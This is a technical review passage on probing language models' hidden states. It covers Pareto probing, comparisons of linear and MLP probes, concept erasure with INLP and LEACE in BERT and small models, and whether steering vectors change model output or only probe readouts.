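Another approach is to plot accuracy against the complexity of the probe. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, call a probe Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a frontier for each source of hidden states. The area under it, the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the whole curve:

PH = ∫ A(c) dc, from c = 0 to the greatest complexity allowed

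where A(c) is the highest accuracy of any probe with complexity up to c.

The result depends on the measure of complexity. For linear probes, one option is the nuclear norm, the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which measures the matrix's overall size. Another, which also works for MLPs, is how accurately the probe fits its training data when the labels are shuffled. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, shuffling gives separate occurrences of the same word unrelated labels.

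When the nuclear norm is used to measure probe complexity, fastText and a separate vector for each word form beat BERT on part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity. *Pareto Probing* presents this as evidence that looking only for simple probes leads to absurd conclusions. But the comparison favoured the word-form vectors, because they were trained along with the probe. Doubling these vectors and halving the probe's weights leaves the probe's predictions unchanged but halves its nuclear norm. FastText didn't have this advantage, though the scale of its vectors may also have affected its result.

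The shuffled-label measure gave a more plausible result on the harder task of recovering a sentence's full dependency tree. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. BERT also came first in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25, slightly below fastText's 0.27.

### Replacing two probes with a sweep

The usual comparison of a linear probe with an MLP probe measures usable information at only two probe sizes. To measure it at more sizes, one could take the MLP probe with a direct linear path, which is a linear probe when it has no hidden units, and add units a few at a time. Each larger probe can do everything the smaller ones can, so usable information should never fall as the probe grows. If the estimate falls, the larger probe trained badly or overfitted. An example is Lee and Kondor's full quadratic probe, which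 scored below the rank-1 version it contains.

In the following invented example, two layers have the same linear score and the same score with 64 hidden units, in bits:

| Hidden units | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Layer B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The gap between the linear and nonlinear probes is 0.9 bits at both layers. At layer A, the nonlinear probe needs only one nonlinear unit, as it does for XOR. Together with the direct linear path, that unit can compute 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) − (x1 + x2) − 1, which is positive when the signs agree and negative when they differ. At layer B, the probe needs many units, so the property may have a complicated form, or the probe may be memorising words. Repeating the sweep over the number of units on a control task and with different amounts of training data would help separate these possibilities.

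*Pareto Probing* covers a broader range of probes: 50 MLPs with zero to five hidden layers for each combination of task, language and source of vectors. On part of speech and dependency labels, the simplest probes were about as accurate as the most complex. This is evidence that little of this grammatical information requires a nonlinear probe, at least for the models and words tested.

Lee and Kondor's quadratic probes can form another sequence, in which each probe adds one product of two weighted sums to the previous probe. With 4,096 coordinates, each product adds about 8,200 coefficients per class.

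A smaller linear probe would also help for lexemes. If it had a hidden layer of 64 weighted sums, it would differ from Li and Subramani's MLP only in lacking the ReLU. Acs and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for inflection.

### Simple probes or strong probes?

Researchers who prefer linear probes usually want to know what information is accessible in a layer. *Where meaning lives* (2026), which studies psychological properties of words, uses them because a stronger probe might reconstruct information that the layer doesn't explicitly encode. This argument is reasonable if "accessible" means accessible to a linear probe. Saphra and Lopez objected in 2019 that most models aren't trained to make information linearly separable, so there is little reason to expect it to be. A low score from a linear probe may just mean that the model encodes the information in another form.

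Strong probes are most useful when it is unclear whether a hidden state contains some information, such as whether BERT's state for *read* reflects that *yesterday* appeared later in the sentence. A strong probe that succeeds on new sentences can settle this, but a failed linear probe can't. Strong probes are much less necessary for word identity in Llama's late layers, because the injectivity results already suggest that the information is there.

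A strong probe's failure to find information doesn't prove that the layer lacks it. In Turkish, fifty attempts at training an MLP on 37,769 words recovered less information from BERT's hidden states than simple fastText vectors provided, although BERT's states very probably contain more. Showing that a layer lacks some information therefore requires an argument about how the model computes that layer. In Llama, for example, there is no path from later words to *read*.

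## Does the model use what the probes read?

A probe with high accuracy shows that some function of the hidden state predicts a property, but the model may never compute that function. To find out whether the model uses the property, researchers change the hidden state and see how the output changes. Their experiments suggest that BERT relies on some of the grammatical information that probes can read but makes little use of the rest, at least in the layers tested. Removing the information also often does the most damage at a different layer from the one where a probe works best.

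### Why a model may ignore readable information

Information can stay in the residual stream after the model last uses it. Suppose a noun's hidden state marks the noun as plural, and attention has copied this to the verb's position by layer 8. Later layers may not use the mark on the noun, but a probe can still read it at layer 12. The model may never have used some of the other information that probes can read. For example, Zhang and Bowman's probes read parts of speech quite accurately from a network with random weights.

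*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* distinguishes functional encodings, which the model uses for its predictions, from spurious ones, which a probe can read but the model doesn't use. A probe can succeed on either kind, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the encoding.

A linear probe can miss a property in XOR form that the model's next layer could still use, so a failed linear probe doesn't show that the model ignores the property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) states that the model can't be using the information if a probe does no better than chance, but that would be true of an ideal probe, not of every linear one.

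### Deleting one direction leaves the information in place

An obvious test is to delete the direction that the probe found. For a linear probe with two classes and weight vector w, the edited hidden state is

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Now w·h′ is zero for every word, so this probe gives the same output for all of them. The researcher runs the rest of the model on h′ and measures the model's accuracy. A large drop supposedly means that the model needs the property, and no drop means that it doesn't.

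In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion doesn't remove the property. Jiang trained small transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (a newer relative of recurrent networks) on three artificial tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones, composing permutations, and counting the depth of nested brackets. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited states. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's score was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

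Jiang explains this with a hidden state that holds two copies of a property, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy. If the model also reads the first copy, its accuracy collapses even though the second still holds the information. But if the model reads the second copy, deleting the direction doesn't change its accuracy, even though it depends on the property.

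The same thing happens without exact copies. Let δ be the difference between the two classes' average hidden states. After the deletion, the averages differ by δ − (w·δ / ‖w‖²) w, which is zero only if w and δ are parallel. A trained probe's weights rarely point exactly along δ, because training also adjusts them to reduce interference from other features.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

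Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, repeats the deletion:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the hidden states so that all of the probe's weighted sums become zero.
3. Train a new probe on the projected states and project again.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common class.

Researchers can combine the projections into one matrix and apply it inside the running model. Removing many directions may harm a model regardless of what those directions encode, so researchers also remove the same number of random directions for comparison.

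Deleting a single direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 percent on the first two of Jiang's tasks. INLP removed between 78 and 98 percent of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4 percent. The models therefore needed the information, and deleting a single direction had not removed it.

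In one run of the tenth combination, a new probe was at chance after INLP, but the model still solved the task. This suggests that the model used a nonlinear encoding, but the probe may just have failed to find the right weights. It was reading the last of the model's four layers, which is normally followed only by a rescaling step and a linear output layer, so a linear probe should have been able to do roughly what the output layer did.

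LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs no repeated training. It gives every class the same average hidden state, so a linear softmax probe can't achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the class scores, so a class's average loss is at least the loss at its average scores. After LEACE, those average scores are the same for every class, so the probe does no better than one that gives every word the same scores.

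For two classes, LEACE computes

h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the average of all hidden states and Σ is their covariance matrix. The fraction measures how far a word lies towards one class, giving less weight to noisy directions, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of δ. Between the two class averages the fraction differs by exactly 1, so the whole difference disappears. Of all the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE's changes the hidden states least on average.

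LEACE removes at most K − 1 directions for K classes, so it needs at most seven for eight inflections. Lexemes are much harder to erase with either method. The average hidden states of 7,848 lexemes could easily span all 4,096 dimensions, and making them equal would erase everything else too. In that case, a drop in the model's performance would not be evidence that it uses lexeme information in particular.

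### What a nonlinear probe can still recover

In the XOR example, past and present tense have the same average hidden state, (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, INLP stops when its first probe fails, and an MLP probe still gets every point right. Information can also survive in less contrived cases, such as when the two tenses end up with the same average but past-tense verbs are more spread out. A probe that measures distance from the average can then partly separate them.

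Even a linear boundary can sometimes beat chance after LEACE, because the guarantee covers cross-entropy, not accuracy. Suppose three past-tense words have values of −1, −1 and 2 on some coordinate, and three present-tense words have values of 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so the best softmax probe ignores the coordinate, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six words correctly.

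Removing nonlinearly encoded information is an unsolved problem. Jiang cites a 2022 study in which Ravfogel and colleagues extended erasure to one type of nonlinear probe and found that another type could still recover the information.

Later layers may be able to use what linear erasure leaves behind. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT, then trained linear probes on the layers after it. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, the later probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. One possible reason is that nonlinear information survived and the next layers made it linear again. Another is that the researchers didn't edit BERT's special tokens, so attention could have brought some information back from there.

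If a model behaves the same after linear erasure of a property, it may not use the property, or it may use a nonlinear encoding of it. Training an MLP probe on the erased states would show how much information about the property is left for the model to use.

### What BERT loses without part of speech

In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues erase a property with INLP and measure how well the model still performs its own task. They first tested the final hidden states of BERT Base. The task was to predict each word while it was visible in the input, and BERT got 94 percent right. The last two columns give this accuracy after they removed random directions or the property itself.

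| Property | Linear probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random | Word accuracy, property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
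| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A linear probe identifies phrase boundaries about 25 points more accurately than the baseline, yet removing this information from the model doesn't reduce its word-prediction accuracy. Removing information about coarse part of speech lowers that accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions does. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only about 0.09, though six properties are too few to estimate it well.

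Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency relations matter for word prediction, because accuracy falls by 87 points when INLP removes them. But INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by 82 points. When they hid the words from BERT and repeated the test, INLP went through 820 directions, more than the hidden state has. Accuracy was then 4.67 percent whether they removed INLP's directions or random ones. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about whether BERT uses dependency relations. Their result for coarse part of speech is much more convincing.

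INLP can also remove features that merely correlate with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the edited model and retrained its output layer. For coarse part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3 percent, above the original 94.1. The test is generous, since the same changes also improved the unedited model by 3 to 4 points. The result shows that the labels can make up for the damage, but INLP may still have removed other features.

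The effect also depended heavily on the type of word. For hidden words, removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy on determiners from 82.3 to 16.6 percent, but on nouns only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent. This makes sense, because knowing that the missing word is a determiner narrows the candidates to a handful, whereas there are thousands of nouns.

### The most readable layer is often not the most important one

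Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from earlier layers and measured word prediction at the model's output. Jiang made a similar comparison in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M (a state-space model) after fine-tuning them to count bracket depth.

| Model and property | Where probes do well | Where removal does most damage |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, part of speech of visible words | all layers, above 80% | layer 11, 41 points |
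| BERT, part of speech of hidden words | the last layers | around layer 3, and layer 12 |
| Pythia-160M, bracket depth | best at layer 11, 98.8% | layer 7, 30 points |
| Mamba-130M, bracket depth | best at layer 23, 99.0% | layer 19, 46 points |

Probes can't accurately read the part of speech of hidden words in BERT's early layers, since the model still has to infer it from context. But when Elazar and colleagues removed the little that was readable at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33 to 42 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 32 percent. Judging by probe accuracy alone, the early layers would have seemed to contribute almost nothing.

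For visible words, the largest effect is at layer 11, although *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* places part of speech in the early layers. The two results are compatible, because part of speech could become readable in an early layer and affect BERT's output in a late one.

Jiang's figures are less reliable as evidence of what each layer needs. They come from deleting a single direction, and Jiang treats the resulting drop only as a measure of how fragile the model is to that deletion. The drop also varied widely across the four runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 points for both models.

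### How BERT carries number from a noun to its verb

Predicting a visible word is an odd test of grammar, because BERT can mostly copy the word. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* uses a task that requires grammatical number. BERT sees a sentence such as *the boy that holds the keys goes to the movies* with *goes* hidden, and succeeds if it gives *goes* a higher probability than *go*. The sentences come from Wikipedia. The study used INLP to remove number from BERT's hidden states, then measured the effect on later layers and on subject-verb agreement.

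Before any removal, linear probes eliminated nearly all uncertainty about the number of nouns and visible verbs at every layer, so the probes alone did not distinguish between BERT's layers. The interventions showed that BERT uses the linear encoding of number, because removing it damaged agreement. They also showed that BERT uses separate encodings for nouns and verbs, and that it passes number from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence.

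This implies that a probe can still read the noun's number almost perfectly in the last four layers, after BERT has already passed it on. Probe accuracy can stay flat across layers even when the model needs the property in only some of them.

This is also some of the best evidence for linear probes. INLP removes only what linear probes can read, so the damage to agreement suggests BERT uses grammatical number in roughly the form those probes read.

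### Steering that only the probe can see

Researchers can also add a property instead of removing it. Li and Subramani tested this for inflection, where their linear probes are accurate at all depths. To turn a past-tense verb such as *jumped* into an *-ing* form, they subtracted the average hidden state of past-tense words from that of *-ing* words and added a multiple of the difference to the verb's hidden state. They counted the steering as successful if their linear probe then classified the word as an *-ing* form. For 1,000 test words, it succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time at all layers of most models.

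These flip rates are almost guaranteed by the arithmetic of a linear probe. Suppose the probe gives the average past-tense word a score of 0.9 for past and 0.05 for *-ing*, and gives the average *-ing* word the reverse. Adding the difference vector once raises the *-ing* score relative to the past score by 1.7, for every word. Adding it five times raises it by 8.5. The probe learned to give scores of 0 and 1, so very few words could resist such a change. (The formula in their appendix weights the averages slightly differently, but it also adds the same amount to a given class's score for every word.)

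The experiment therefore mostly confirms that the probe can tell the average past-tense word from the average *-ing* word, which its accuracy had already shown. The flip rate would be just as high if the model did not use this direction at all. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they measured changes in the classifier, not in the model's output.

They also claim in their abstract that steering works less well in strongly compressed middle layers, where very few directions account for most of the variance, as in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The results they describe don't support this. The only exception they name to the high flip rates is DeBERTa V3 Large, where steering suddenly gets worse about three-quarters of the way through the layers, but they list DeBERTa among the models that compress gradually.

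### Can a probe predict where steering will work?

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, judges steering by the model's output. The prompts have one-token answers, such as *Paris is the capital of*. Billa adds a mean-difference vector at one layer and measures how much the probability of a target answer rises. Two measures of readability might predict this:

- **A_lin** applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix to a middle layer's hidden state. It is the share of prompts for which the correct answer gets the highest score. This readout, the logit lens, needs no training.
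- **A_mlp** first adds a correction to the hidden state, which a trained MLP with 512 hidden units computes, and then applies the same output matrix.

Billa calls A_mlp − A_lin the probe gap. A_lin predicts steering well. In five models, the highest A_lin in any layer has a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, across about two dozen pairs of concepts such as Europe and Asia. Part of this correlation comes from pairs for which both values are near zero. Among pairs with A_lin above 0.1, the correlation is still 0.84 to 0.93 in three of the models but only about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B.

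A_lin also helps choose the layer to steer. The table below shows how much the target's probability rose in Gemma 2 2B when Billa steered at the best layer, at the layer with the highest A_lin (excluding the final layer), and at the layer where a trained linear probe was most accurate.

| Task | Best layer | Highest A_lin | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
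| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.034 |

The trained probe was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, so tiny differences decided which layer had the highest accuracy. It did very badly on sequences but nearly as well as A_lin on arithmetic.

Billa doesn't report how well A_mlp or the gap correlates with steering. A_mlp looks like a poor predictor of the right layer to steer. For sequences, it was already 0.91 at layer 5, but steering at layer 13, where A_lin was still zero, had no effect.

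The evidence doesn't establish Billa's interpretation of a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. A_lin can be zero even when a trained linear probe would succeed, because the output matrix is only one linear readout. In one test, a trained linear correction (with a constant) raised the score for geography at layer 22 from 0.26 to 0.70. The MLP may also have learned some answers itself, since it got every geography prompt right, while Gemma's own first choice was right for only 60 percent.

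The accuracy gap between an MLP probe and a linear probe differs from Billa's gap because researchers train both probes on the property. If a layer held tense in a single direction that the output matrix did not use, the accuracy gap would be zero and Billa's gap could be close to 1. The two gaps also concern different information, since Billa's measures test whether the hidden state already points to the next token, while an inflection probe tests for the grammatical form of the current word.

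Billa's results provide little evidence about inflection itself. One pair of concepts is singular and plural, with a highest A_lin of 0.14 and a steering effect of 0.05, but there the model has to produce the word *singular* or *plural*. A model can make its verbs agree without being able to name the category. The word-transformation prompts include plurals and past tenses, but Billa steered towards *thin*, the answer to an antonym question.

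A more direct test would be to add the plural vector to the hidden state of *key* in *the key to the cabinet* and check whether the model then gives *are* a higher probability than *is*. Researchers could repeat this at each layer to find where the change still affects the verb, then compare the effect across layers with the accuracy of both probes.
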